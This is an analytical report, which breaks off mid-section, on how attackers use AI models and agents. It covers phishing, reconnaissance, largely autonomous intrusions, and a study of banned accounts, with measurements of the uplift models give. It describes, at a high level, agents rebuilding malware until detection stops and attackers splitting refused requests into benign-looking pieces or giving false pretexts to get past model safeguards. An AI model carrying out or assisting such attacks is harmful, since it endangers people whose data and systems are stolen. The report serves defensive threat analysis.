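A model that writes well is an obvious tool for phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening malicious files. Clumsy grammar and odd phrasing used to give many of these emails away, and a model can remove both. APT42, an Iranian government-backed group, used Gemini to research possible targets and to devise a believable persona from a target's biography. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, APT42 also used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages and to explain unfamiliar phrases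 and references, which helps attackers understand their targets as well as write to them.

Attackers also still ask models for pieces of code. In the Google Threat Intelligence Group study of January 2025, Russian groups had Gemini convert publicly available malware into another programming language and add encryption to existing code. Google later found that malware used against Ukrainian organisations contained harmless filler code, apparently written by a model to disguise what the rest of the code did. An AI website builder probably helped criminals make COINBAIT, a fake cryptocurrency exchange that collected people's login details. In these cases the model finished its part before the victim encountered the result, and people or conventional software carried out the rest of the operation.

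The boundary is also hardest to draw in phishing. In what Google calls "rapport-building phishing", a model exchanges many messages with the victim to gain their trust before the attacker sends anything malicious. Each reply from the victim is feedback, and the model needs to remember what it has already told them. If no person chooses what the model sends, this is multi-step misuse, even though the model produces only text.

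## How are models used for reconnaissance?

Attackers use models to research people and organisations, and to survey the computer systems that those organisations expose to the internet. To research people, they mostly ask a chatbot questions and read the answers. They have moved further towards using agents to survey systems, probably because software can check for itself whether a server responds or a password works. GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group that Anthropic described in September 2026, did both kinds of research and left much of it running unattended.

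### People and organisations

Deceptive emails work best when they are tailored to the recipient, which takes research. UNC2970, a North Korean government-backed group, poses as corporate recruiters to reach people in the defence industry. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that UNC2970 had used Gemini to research major cybersecurity and defence companies, including specific technical jobs and their salaries. A fake recruiter needs those details because an engineer would notice an unrealistic salary.

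Google described three other groups that used Gemini to research targets in late 2025. The table shows what each group looked for and what Google saw it do next.

| Group | What it looked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| UNC2970 (North Korea) | Job roles and salaries at cybersecurity and defence companies | No specific attack reported |
| UNC6418 (unattributed) | Email addresses and account credentials | Phishing against all of those accounts shortly afterwards |
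| Temp.HEX (China) | Details on individuals, including some in Pakistan, and on separatist organisations | No direct targeting from this research, but similar targets in Pakistan soon after |
| APT42 (Iran) | Official email addresses, and business partners it could use as a pretext | No specific attack reported |

UNC6418 is the clearest case because it looked up specific accounts and then attacked them by email, in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector. Google doesn't say whether the emails deceived anyone. The two cases with no reported attack are hard to interpret. Google disabled the accounts and other assets it had linked to each group, which may have stopped the research before it led to an attack. The groups may also have approached their targets somewhere Google couldn't see.

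By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported that attackers were asking models for detailed hierarchies of departments at large companies, especially finance, internal security and human resources, and for the companies' relationships with suppliers and other third parties. Google's analysts said this helps attackers write to people with administrative privileges or access to sensitive data, instead of sending everyone the same email. One attacker tried to identify the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer and asked for photos of the target using it. Google didn't say who these attackers worked for or whether the models gave correct answers.

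According to IT Brew (2025), OpenAI banned users with apparent links to Chinese government entities who were profiling particular targets, and said its models had returned only publicly available information. NTD's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* describes a later case in which accounts that probably originated in China asked about US persons, online forums and the locations of federal buildings. The same accounts had the model write emails inviting state-level officials and policy analysts to take part in paid consultations, so this case is unusual in showing both the research and the planned approach.

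Some groups mainly want a steady supply of information. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a Russia-based group that experimented with using models in bots that monitor messaging channels for anything of interest to the Russian authorities.

Attackers also continue researching people after a break-in, using material that was never public. GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September 2026 cases, used AI to gather information from public sources and build target lists for phishing. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel guest Wi-Fi. It could then pick out further targets, particularly people connected with Ukraine, by combining guest records with data stolen from guests' devices. Anthropic doesn't say how much of that matching the model did.

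### Exposed systems

A survey of exposed systems lists what an organisation has connected to the internet, what software it runs and where that software may be weak. Conventional programs have done this for decades. A model can add some judgement about what to look at next and which results matter, as one did in the GTG-1002 campaign.

In the simplest cases, the attacker gives the model reconnaissance results to analyse. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that APT31, a Chinese group, gave Gemini a false pretext, had it analyse the results of security tests against specific US targets, and used it to plan further tests.

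A suspected Chinese group used agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. One agent kept a lasting record of exposed systems, while a second set of agents looked for weaknesses and checked whether they were real. Google Threat Intelligence Group thought this combination pointed towards reconnaissance that could expand with very little human oversight. Google did not report whether the group got into either organisation.

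Agents can also sort material that attackers have already collected. In September 2026, CyberInsider reported that Google had discovered an exposed server running a reconnaissance platform built around agents. The platform later appeared as a working dashboard that sorted stolen secrets, such as login keys for cloud and AI services, and checked whether they were valid. This check is useful because many stolen passwords and keys no longer work. The dashboard held more than 23,800 secrets, but that figure doesn't show how many were still usable.

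A China-linked espionage group asked Gemini to help design a framework that would survey a target and do other early intrusion work by itself. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the project never got past development, and Google shut down the assets behind it. But attackers who can't build a framework may be able to download one. In November, Otto reported that Google had seen publicly available attack frameworks used against a US aerospace organisation and organisations across Asia.

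### GTG-10007

The operators of GTG-10007 probably lived in Changsha, in China's Hunan province. Anthropic identified two of them as undergraduates in the school of computer and communication engineering at a university in Hunan. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive cyber role at another. Anthropic calls the operation espionage and says some of the collected material matched state intelligence priorities, but it does not name a sponsor.

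The group ran five lines of work at once, using shared tools and servers. It broke into networks, searched security products for unknown flaws, developed malware, collected public material, and surveyed foreign government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia.

A lead agent divided the reconnaissance among many other agents, which worked in parallel. It did the same with the work that followed a successful break-in. The group saved its target lists, stolen credentials, standing instructions and the state of each operation between sessions, so a new session could resume a campaign without anyone explaining it to the model again.

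The group's agents surveyed exposed systems in a loop. They looked for systems in sectors that interested the group, identified what those systems were, and compared possible entry points with known vulnerabilities. They stored the findings in the project's memory and used them to widen the set of targets for the next round. The group directed this loop at several foreign government and diplomatic agencies and more than a dozen Chinese companies.

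Anthropic also writes in its September 2026 account that people are still heavily involved in choosing targets. The operators may have chosen the sectors and the agents the organisations within them, but Anthropic doesn't say whether a person approved each organisation the agents added.

Thirteen further agents collected public material on a fixed schedule, without human involvement. They visited public US military and government websites, including pages with contract notices, and followed social media personas. The group also collected military doctrine, regional defence news and policy sources. Other software summarised and scored the agents' findings in the style of an intelligence report. It sent these digests to a portal, but Anthropic doesn't say who read them.

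The search for unknown flaws was also largely automated. It found several flaws in a major security product used to detect intruders, and the group confirmed them in its own lab. One workflow aimed at network appliances found more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The group developed working exploits for several families of these appliances and tried to exploit the same appliances at government organisations in several countries. A survey of exposed systems is much more valuable once a group has a working exploit, because it can show which organisations own the vulnerable appliance.

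In all, GTG-10007 targeted roughly fifty organisations, in sectors that included education, energy, healthcare and finance as well as government. Anthropic describes the outcome at three of them:

- At an education-technology company, the group extracted hundreds of megabytes of students' personal data from cloud storage.
- At a retail company, it reached internal machines and showed that it could change the live systems.
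- From a Southeast Asian government agency, it retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses.

Anthropic doesn't say that the other targets resisted the attacks, so the three known successes out of fifty can't be treated as a success rate. It is also unclear how the citizen records in the third case were obtained, because they came from another country and Anthropic writes that the operators concentrated their hands-on efforts "exclusively on domestic China victims". The agents may have retrieved the records without an operator taking over, or the records may have been on a system that needed no real break-in, but Anthropic's account doesn't directly support either explanation.

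Reconnaissance plausibly helped operators break in, but the evidence is incomplete. Operators stepped in when automated exploitation had produced a way in, or when they had access through weak or stolen passwords and exposed management consoles. Surveys can find exposed consoles, but Anthropic doesn't trace any of these three ways in to a particular search.

### Why reconnaissance suits models

Much of what an attacker wants to know is public. Companies publish job advertisements, suppliers name their customers, and governments post contracts. A model that can search the web can read all of this without special access. Even when no single page contains a secret, an attacker can often learn something useful by combining several, which is an ordinary task for a language model.

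There is also too much material for people to read. At one minute each, a person would need almost 400 hours, or about ten working weeks, to go through the 23,800 secrets in Google's September case. A simple program could also test many of them if they all had a familiar format. Models are more useful when the material varies, as with defence news and contract notices from many websites.

Mistakes in reconnaissance are usually cheap. If a model names the wrong head of finance, the attacker loses an email, whereas a clumsy action inside a network can alert the defenders and end the operation. But cheap mistakes add up when a survey is large, as an invented example shows. Suppose an agent surveys 10,000 systems, of which 50 have a weakness that the attacker can use. It correctly flags 90% of the weak systems and wrongly flags 5% of the others:

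weak systems flagged: 50 × 0.90 = 45

sound systems flagged: 9,950 × 0.05 ≈ 498

Only about 8% of the flagged systems are actually weak, so a person working through the list would waste most of their time. Suppose the agent then tests every flagged system again, and the second test removes 95% of the false alarms without losing any real weaknesses. The list would then contain about 25 false alarms and 45 real weaknesses, so about 64% of the systems on it would actually be weak.

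GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal in Anthropic's September cases, used a check of this kind. The operator defined the scope for each target, agents explored it in parallel, and the workflow retested their findings for working access before adding them to a report. Attackers who use models to research people have no equivalent test. An attacker may not learn that the model invented a business partner until the target fails to reply, and the target could have other reasons for not replying.

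Each finding also leads to the next question. If the criminals interested in the insurance company read a job advertisement that mentions its payroll software, they may want to know who supplies the software, and then who at the insurer deals with the supplier. None of these questions is difficult, but nobody could have listed them all in advance. An agent can keep following such leads for as long as its operator pays for it.

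These advantages are weaker for active reconnaissance, which can leave traces on the target's servers. In CyberScoop's *Google finds state-sponsored hackers use AI at ‘all stages’ of attack cycle*, Google's John Hultquist said that espionage groups in particular may not want the speed and scale of agents if they make an operation easier to detect. He expected smaller criminal groups to benefit more, on average, than state-sponsored hackers.

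### Why outsiders struggle to recognise it

Google Threat Intelligence Group said that UNC2970's research "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance". A genuine recruiter also wants to know what defence companies pay their engineers. Google made a similar comment about APT31, because a company's own security team might ask a model to interpret the same kinds of test result.

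Journalists' research also overlaps with reconnaissance. A reporter investigating a ministry may look up its officials, their responsibilities and the firms that supply it. A defence think tank could run agents much like GTG-10007's thirteen to read contract notices every morning and circulate a summary. GTG-10007's agents look sinister mainly because the people running them were also breaking into networks.

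The target usually knows even less about the reconnaissance than the model's developer does. It can't tell why someone read its public pages, and if the model answered from its training data or another website, the target has no record at all. A scan reaches the target's servers, but so do many others from security companies, researchers and criminals.

Developers rely on context, such as a link to a known group or a later attack, to identify reconnaissance. This probably skews their findings, because an attacker with no known history who asks careful questions can pass for a recruiter, and that research may never appear in anyone's statistics.

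### What the model added

Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) says that AI shortens the time between choosing a target and first contacting it. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how much time attackers save or whether they learn anything they would otherwise have missed. In a case that included help with reconnaissance and phishing, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* concluded that the users had mainly sought "incremental efficiency in existing workflows".

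A fair comparison would give the same targets to two equally skilled teams, one with a model and one with ordinary search tools, and measure what each found and how long it took. Neither Google's cases nor Anthropic's account of GTG-10007 includes such a comparison. OpenAI found that its models returned only public information in the cases it examined. This suggests that a patient person could have found the same facts, but it doesn't show that a person would have had the patience, especially with fifty organisations to research.

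Ordinary software can also handle very large searches. One French-speaking criminal whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and used a conventional scanning program to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. This search and a second collection effort supplied the credentials for most of the confirmed breaches that Anthropic associates with this person. Anthropic doesn't say how much the model contributed to the search.

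## How much of a real attack do models now carry out, and what does that add?

In the best-documented attacks of 2026, models did most of the hands-on work between the choice of a target and the theft of its data. People picked the targets, built or adjusted the system that ran the attack, and decided what to do with the stolen data. What the models added is harder to establish, because some of these attackers had been breaking into networks for years without AI, and nobody can observe how the same attack would have gone without a model.

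Much of the detail comes from cases Anthropic published in September 2026. The attackers in three of them were a Russian espionage group, a loose collection of data thieves and one politically motivated individual. Anthropic selected its most notable cases and says they aren't typical, so they are a better guide to how far AI-run attacks can go than to the average attack.

### Espionage: GTG-20006

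GTG-20006 is the Russian group that broke into hotel Wi-Fi companies. Anthropic's attribution agrees with public reports that link the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. That figure includes targets of planning and reconnaissance as well as live operations, so the group may not have broken into all of them.

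The known thefts were still large. The group took mail records from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office. It took a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system. The group also took more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies from a government technology authority in North Africa.

The group used AI at every stage, but its members controlled some stages more closely than others. The phishing was largely automated. Workflows registered web addresses, set up servers, sent the emails and watched for victims, and a person intervened mainly to refine their instructions. In the break-ins, the model ran commands on victims' systems, collected passwords and moved between systems under the group's direction, and a person made each targeting decision. Once the group had access, scheduled jobs renewed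 the stolen logins and copied files from cloud storage without human involvement.

GTG-20006 also automated the work of keeping its malware undetected, which used to take attackers a lot of labour. Once a security product can recognise a piece of malware, the attacker normally has to produce a new version. This group had agents monitor for detection, modify and rebuild any detected malware until the detection stopped, then prepare the new version for use. Anthropic concludes that AI has "inverted the cost back onto defenders", but also says that attackers can outpace detection this way "at least in theory". That caution is sensible, because changing a file doesn't change what an intruder does with it, and many defenders also watch for suspicious behaviour, such as an employee's account suddenly downloading an entire mailbox.

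### Data theft: GTG-50014

GTG-50014 covers several clusters of criminals whom Anthropic suspects of being ShinyHunters affiliates. They used different tools but worked similarly. They found working credentials, got in, went straight for databases of customer records, and threatened to publish the data unless the victim paid. If the victim hosted software for other businesses, they often went after those businesses' data too.

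The operators often gave the model only a general goal, such as retrieving data from a broad set of targets. The model then studied the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and continued until it had finished. Anthropic says that very often the operator may not have understood the systems involved. This probably changes who can do such work, since an intruder used to have to know, or slowly learn, how a company stored its data.

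Anthropic gives times for three of the intrusions.

| Victim | What the attackers did | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An enterprise software company | Went from first access to bulk data theft | "Only hours" |
| Another victim | Went from one stolen developer credential to full control of its cloud systems | About 3 hours |
| A software provider with business customers | Copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 corporate networks | About 34 hours |

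Agents did nearly all the work at the software provider, where the thieves also extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

All three times exclude the work of getting a login or a foothold, which could take far longer, as with the affiliate who searched 1.8 million Android apps for credentials. The number of tokens is also a poor measure of effort, because someone who reaches a database of logged-in users can copy thousands of entries at once. The times are more useful for judging how long defenders have to react. An organisation that reviews its security alerts every morning might not notice either of the first two intrusions until it was over.

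More autonomy didn't necessarily mean more damage. At a different software provider, an attacker extracted data from thousands of customer organisations. Anthropic describes Claude as playing more of a supporting role in that attack, helping the attacker understand the provider's interfaces and build tools for bulk export. Several of the most serious compromises in the September account came from operations where a person directed every step.

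### Hacktivism: GTG-50029

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist working alone attacked European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and the companies that supply their software. The hacktivist used stolen access to AI services for the month-long campaign and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of the 42 targets that Anthropic tracked. The year before, the state-sponsored group GTG-1002 had got into only a handful of about 30 targets. The hacktivist had newer models and probably easier targets, since a political party rarely has the defences of a large technology company.

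A framework divided the work among agents, which examined the targets before and after logging in, reviewed code and checked findings from different models. The hacktivist also used Claude to write and debug a program that exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, and the program worked against at least four victims' sites. Agents extracted about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns.

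The hacktivist then built a search engine to expose people. It combined data from the break-ins with tens of millions of rows of other data, including health identifiers and information from breaches of justice systems. The hacktivist put it on the dark web, where visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement. Building it was mostly ordinary software engineering, such as importing files in different formats, matching records and ranking results. A project like that used to take one person a great deal of time. The search engine may have harmed more people than any single break-in did.

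It is unclear from Anthropic's account how many of the decisions inside each target the hacktivist made, because Anthropic usually writes that "the actor" did something even where Claude may have done it. But its overview places this case and GTG-50014 at the most autonomous end of its range, where agents worked on several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. Anthropic places GTG-20006 lower because a person chose each target.

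| Case | Mainly people | Mainly the model |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Choosing each target, directing break-ins, refining the workflows | Running the phishing, rebuilding malware, executing parts of break-ins, extracting and sorting data |
| GTG-50014 | Setting general goals, making money from the data | Exploring victims' systems, writing and running scripts, extracting data |
| GTG-50029 | Choosing political targets, publishing the data | Reconnaissance, reviewing code, helping to write exploits and the search engine, extracting data |

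### From a six-hour campaign to "Stage 5"

Google's incident investigators work with victims, so they see attacks from the defending side. Google Threat Intelligence Group's report of 8 September 2026 includes the credential-theft campaign that took less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE, the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then assembled a framework from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt, instructions for agents and ready-made playbooks. The framework collected thousands of credentials. It handled its own errors and changed network addresses without an operator, and its traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's addresses.

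SecurityBrief Asia reports that the six hours included planning. The attacker had a narrower task than GTG-1002 and brought playbooks prepared in advance. Even so, building a scaffold, which Klein had called the hardest part of GTG-1002's system, had evidently become much easier.

In September, Google still said it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous attack pipeline against real targets. On 30 October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave defenders guidance on recent intrusions that were "highly-automated" and used agent frameworks meant for penetration testing. Just over two weeks later, Google reported what it believes was the first attack that AI ran from end to end.

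Google's researchers found the system behind this attack, which they named exploit_agent, on an exposed server. Otto explains that it compares widely used software before and after a patch, infers which flaw the patch fixes, then writes a program to exploit the flaw and runs it automatically. The server also held scripts for exploring networks from the inside, guessing passwords and installing backdoors, one of which removed rival attackers' backdoors. Stolen data suggested that the victims were French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews notes that Google didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked, so its effectiveness is unclear.

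A person still had to set exploit_agent up. One file contained instructions on where to enter the keys for AI services, and someone presumably chose to focus on French websites. The file also contributed to Google's view, based on Russian-language comments in the code, that the hackers spoke Russian. Such comments are fairly weak evidence of who the hackers were, because people can copy code or plant comments. Google did not name a group or country.

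Mancini (2026), in *Google*, an article for The Hill, reports that Google also rated the threat on a scale of autonomy and found it had reached "Stage 5", in which AI models carry out multiple stages of the attack lifecycle with at least one human operator involved. Mancini doesn't define the other stages or say how many there are, so the number is hard to interpret by itself. The definition also seems to conflict with Otto's report that no human was in the loop at any point. Both can be right if a person launches the system and then takes no part in the individual steps.

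Taken literally, Mancini's definition would also cover GTG-1002's 2025 campaign. Google may be counting only what its own analysts have seen, or its full definition may be stricter. Either way, the decisions people kept for themselves are a better basis for comparing cases than the stage number. GTG-1002's operators still approved the major steps during an attack, whereas the people behind exploit_agent seem to have made their decisions beforehand.

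### What uplift means

A model can carry out nine-tenths of an attack and still add almost nothing, if the attacker could have finished the job just as well with older software. What the model adds is called uplift, which Anthropic describes as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it.

Anthropic looks at uplift in speed, scale and depth. Speed is how quickly an attacker gets from one point to another, such as from a stolen credential to control of a victim's cloud systems. Scale is how many targets the attacker can handle. Depth is less clearly defined, but it seems to mean how far an attacker can get into a system and how much specialist knowledge they can bring to it. For example, an operator gains depth when a model helps them steal from a database they don't understand.

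Investigators can see what an attacker did with AI, but to measure uplift they would also need to know what the same attacker, with the same skills and targets, would have done without it. That comparison should still give the attacker every tool other than AI. Gizmodo quotes Google's September report as acknowledging that script-based automation "has long been a staple" of attackers' work, so comparing an agent with someone typing each command by hand would exaggerate the uplift.

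The result also depends on how uplift is measured. In an invented example, an expert group breaks into 10 organisations a year with ordinary tools and 30 with agents, while a beginner goes from none to 3. The group's uplift is 20 break-ins, or a factor of three. The beginner's is 3 break-ins, which can't be expressed as a factor because the starting point is zero. Judged by the number of victims, AI mainly helps experts here, but someone counting new attackers would worry more about beginners.

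Judging what the attackers in the three September cases would have done without AI takes some guesswork. ShinyHunters was already known for large data thefts, and Anthropic acknowledges that criminals were searching the internet for ways into networks before AI, so some of the affiliates' thefts would probably have happened anyway. GTG-20006 presumably had capable staff of its own. The hacktivist's campaign is the most likely to have depended on AI, because one person did so much in so little time. But Anthropic doesn't say what that person could do beforehand, and the record might look much the same for a professional programmer as for a talented beginner.

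How much a model adds to an attack depends on what it is compared with. An attacker who loses access to Claude may switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one, so a developer deciding whether to restrict a particular model needs to compare it with the best alternative the attacker could get. Comparing with no AI at all is right for judging how AI as a whole has changed cybercrime.

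A controlled study could provide the missing evidence on what models add. Participants would attack copies of the same mock company, with a randomly chosen half using an agent, and the study would report results for beginners and experts separately. The mock company might have no defenders watching, and the model might be out of date by the time the results appeared. The study would still provide stronger evidence than an investigator's sense of how many people an operation used to need, which is mostly what Anthropic relies on.

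### Skill, labour and speed

Anthropic and John Hultquist disagree less than Anthropic's heading "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers" suggests. Hultquist thinks attackers are mostly exploiting known weaknesses faster, without groundbreaking methods. Anthropic also calls the attacks familiar and says that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique.

Hultquist and Anthropic appear to disagree because they use the word "sophisticated" differently. Hultquist is talking about methods, while Anthropic's examples are mostly about the size and organisation of an operation, with custom tools, many victims and huge amounts of sorted data. An operation can use only known methods and still have been too much work for one person before AI.

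Anthropic has better evidence that models save labour than that they make up for a lack of skill. Investigators can often tell roughly how many people were behind an operation, but the people in these cases weren't obviously unskilled. GTG-20006 was a state espionage group, and ShinyHunters affiliates were practised criminals. Even the two students in GTG-10007 had relevant training. The hacktivist built a custom scanner and found a new flaw in WordPress, though perhaps with a lot of help. These cases show that a few capable people can now do the work of many, but Anthropic's heading makes a broader claim.

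The word "reach" in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) fits the evidence, because a small group can reach as many targets as a state service without matching its patience, secrecy or ability to break into a well-defended network.

Hultquist's account also has exceptions. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a criminal group had a zero-day exploit, a program that uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google believed the criminals had developed it with AI, the first such case it had identified. According to dig.watch's *Google warns adversaries are industrialising AI-enabled cyberattacks*, the exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity after the password. The criminals planned to use it against many victims, but Google's discovery may have prevented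 the campaign. SiliconANGLE later called this the first "confirmed" case of its kind, a stronger claim than Google's.

Attackers also seem to be exploiting more zero-days. Otto reports that Google counted 22 in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. If AI is responsible, Hultquist's description could soon be out of date. But August is only one month, the count doesn't separate attackers who used AI from those who didn't, and better detection would also raise it.

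Data on how intruders get in give Hultquist more support. Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* covers intrusions into systems that customers run on Google Cloud. The share of entries through flaws in third-party software rose from 2.9% in the first half of 2025 to 44.5% in the second, while the share through weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. The attackers mainly used known flaws, and Google suggests they increasingly prefer faster, more automated ways in.

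This fits the idea that AI speeds up the exploitation of known flaws, but Google didn't measure whether attackers had used AI. A rise that steep could come from one or two flaws that many attackers exploited at once, and the data cover only some of Google's customers. Broader breach datasets, such as Verizon's, can help check whether a shift goes beyond one cloud provider, but they can't easily separate AI's effect from other causes.

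### Why faster and cheaper attacks matter

Even when attackers use the same methods, working faster affects who becomes a victim. When a vendor releases a patch, attackers can study it to find the flaw it fixes, then try to exploit that flaw before organisations install the patch. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a program, and 900 of them still haven't installed a patch two days after its release, 400 after a week and 100 after a month.

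| When attackers have a working exploit | Organisations still exposed |
|---|---|
| After 30 days | 100 |
| After 7 days | 400 |
| After 2 days | 900 |

The flaw and the method are the same in every row. An organisation that takes ten days to install a patch would be safe from the slowest attackers but exposed to the others. exploit_agent was designed to exploit flaws before organisations patch them.

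So far, many attackers are using exploits that don't work. On 21 October 2026, vendors patched two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto says most were useless and probably AI-generated.

But attacks can get worse on average and still become more profitable. Anthropic argues that AI lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged, so targets that were barely worth attacking become worthwhile. Suppose an attempt costs a criminal $2,000 in skilled labour, succeeds 5% of the time and brings in $20,000 when it does. On average, the criminal loses money:

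0.05 × $20,000 − $2,000 = −$1,000

Now suppose that agents cut the cost to $200 but succeed only half as often:

0.025 × $20,000 − $200 = $300

Each attempt is now less likely to work, but criminals have a reason to make as many as possible. The extra attacks would mainly hit organisations such as small charities and local newspapers, which had been fairly safe because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time.

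## Why does most recorded use come before the attack is launched?

Attacks in which a model does most of the hands-on work are still a small part of the misuse that developers record. In Anthropic's study of banned accounts, most attackers used a model to write malicious software or hide it from security programs, and only about one in fifteen used it to move through a victim's network. Models are good at programming, and mistakes matter less before an attack than during one, which probably explains some of the difference. But developers often can no longer observe attackers by the time the attack begins, so some later use may be missing from their records.

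### The study of 832 accounts

Anthropic's automated safeguards or its investigators found the 832 accounts, which the company banned in the year to March 2026. Guru and colleagues summarised what each account had done, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to version 18 of the MITRE framework. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering all 14 tactics in that version.

The table shows how many accounts used a model for each of several main purposes, and which stage of an attack the framework's label for that purpose suggests.

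| Purpose | Share of accounts | Stage the label suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69.0% | Preparing |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% | Avoiding notice |
| Taking data from a victim's computer | 55.9% | Collecting data |
| Disabling or bypassing security software | 54.9% | Avoiding notice |
| Running malicious code inside legitimate programs | 30.3% | Avoiding notice |
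| Privilege escalation and impact | 22.5% | Gaining wider permissions; causing damage |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% | Spreading through the network |

Attackers used a model to develop capabilities on 574 accounts and for lateral movement on 54. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers use models more in the early stages, and less once they have to adapt to a live network. The researchers also saw relatively little use of models for some common parts of real attacks, such as manipulating a company's cloud systems.

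The observations seem to measure how many different techniques each account used, not how often it used them. Dividing the 13,873 observations by the 832 accounts gives about 17 per account, close to the median of 16 different techniques, so the researchers probably counted each technique once per account. If so, an agent that moved through forty networks adds no more to the total than a person who asked for help moving through one.

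The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it probably leaves out people whom Anthropic banned after a few requests, before they had much chance to get inside a network. Including them might make use look even more concentrated in the early stages.

### Writing code counts the same as running it

Defence evasion was the most common tactic in the study, and about 84% of accounts used a model for it. Some of this use may have come before the attack, because an attacker can disguise a program weeks before sending it to anyone, as well as hide from security software while inside a network.

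Verizon analysed an earlier version of the same data, covering 793 accounts over 11 months. It explains that the classification includes both people who had the model write code for a technique and people who had the model carry it out. So a programmer who asks for malware that can switch off antivirus software is recorded the same way as an agent that switches it off on a victim's machine.

Defence evasion is also a very broad tactic. The researchers counted 64 techniques under it, including mobile ones, and found 32 in use, so one piece of malware can easily produce several entries. Sorting the old data into MITRE's newer tactics, stealth and defense impairment, would separate techniques for hiding from techniques for sabotaging defences, but it wouldn't show which accounts had attacked anyone.

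The figure for taking data from victims' computers has the same problem. The label suggests late-stage work, and more than half of the accounts used a model for it. Many of them were probably writing data-stealing malware to use later, though the published figures can't confirm this. If every label is taken literally, it is hard to argue from the table that use comes mainly before the attack.

Work labelled as preparation can also happen late in an attack. According to Anthropic, the hacktivist GTG-50029 built a backdoor right after finding a flaw that allowed file uploads to a victim's website. The MITRE framework classes writing malware as preparation, even though this attack was already well under way.

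The lateral movement figure includes accounts whose users only wanted code, so as far as Anthropic could tell, at most 54 of the 832 accounts used the model itself to move through a network.

### The risk score

The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Guru and colleagues build it from three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's harmful intent is, how skilled they are, what investigators know about them from other sources, and how they try to avoid detection.
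- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface is. Coding agents and direct access for programs score higher than a chat window, because they make it easier to automate actions.
- Impact, up to 30 points, covers the actual or potential consequences of the AI's involvement.

Two invented accounts show why it matters that the score adds these parts instead of multiplying them. The last column multiplies the three parts, each as a fraction of its maximum, and scales the result to 100.

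| Account | Threat | Vulnerability | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled malware author, no known victim | 30 | 25 | 0 | 55 | 0 |
| Clumsy data thief, one small victim | 15 | 20 | 10 | 45 | 8 |

Adding the scores is more useful than multiplying them to a developer who hopes to act before there is a victim, because it ranks the malware author higher. Multiplying puts the author below the thief only because nobody has found a victim of the malware yet.

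GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics and received the maximum score of 100. The number of techniques doesn't explain that score, because several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Across all accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the score was only 0.27, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation shows that the number of techniques accounts for about 7% of the variation in scores.

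The number of techniques an account used is also a weak indicator of skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter companion to the study, reports that the least skilled accounts used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

Counting techniques fails here because a count doesn't show how they fit together. Someone who asks a chatbot thirty unrelated questions over several months can match GTG-1002's total. A count also doesn't show who did the work. In GTG-1002's campaign, the model gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, then a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine. The framework's entries would be the same if a person had done all of it by hand.

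The stage at which an account used the model was a somewhat better guide to its score. The 54 accounts with lateral movement averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Some of this gap may come from the scoring method itself, because Guru and colleagues list lateral movement among the activities with the highest risk weight.

### Five possible explanations

Attackers may use AI mostly before an attack because models are better suited to preparation. Developers may also lose track of attackers too soon, so a lot of later use could go unrecorded. There is some evidence for both explanations.

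#### Preparation resembles ordinary programming

Models are trained to write and repair code, which is much of what attackers do to prepare. These requests are often dual-use, so developers find them hard to refuse. In October 2025, OpenAI described a Russian-speaking malware developer. Its models had refused the person's openly malicious requests. The person then asked for separate pieces of code, each with possible legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere.

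Verizon's analysis fits this explanation too. For each technique in Anthropic's data, Verizon counted how many known malicious programs or attack tools already used it. The median was 55, and less than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. So attackers mostly asked for help with things that many programmers had done before. But familiarity can't be the whole explanation, because attacks on cloud systems are also familiar, yet they are relatively rare in the study.

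#### Live networks demand reliability

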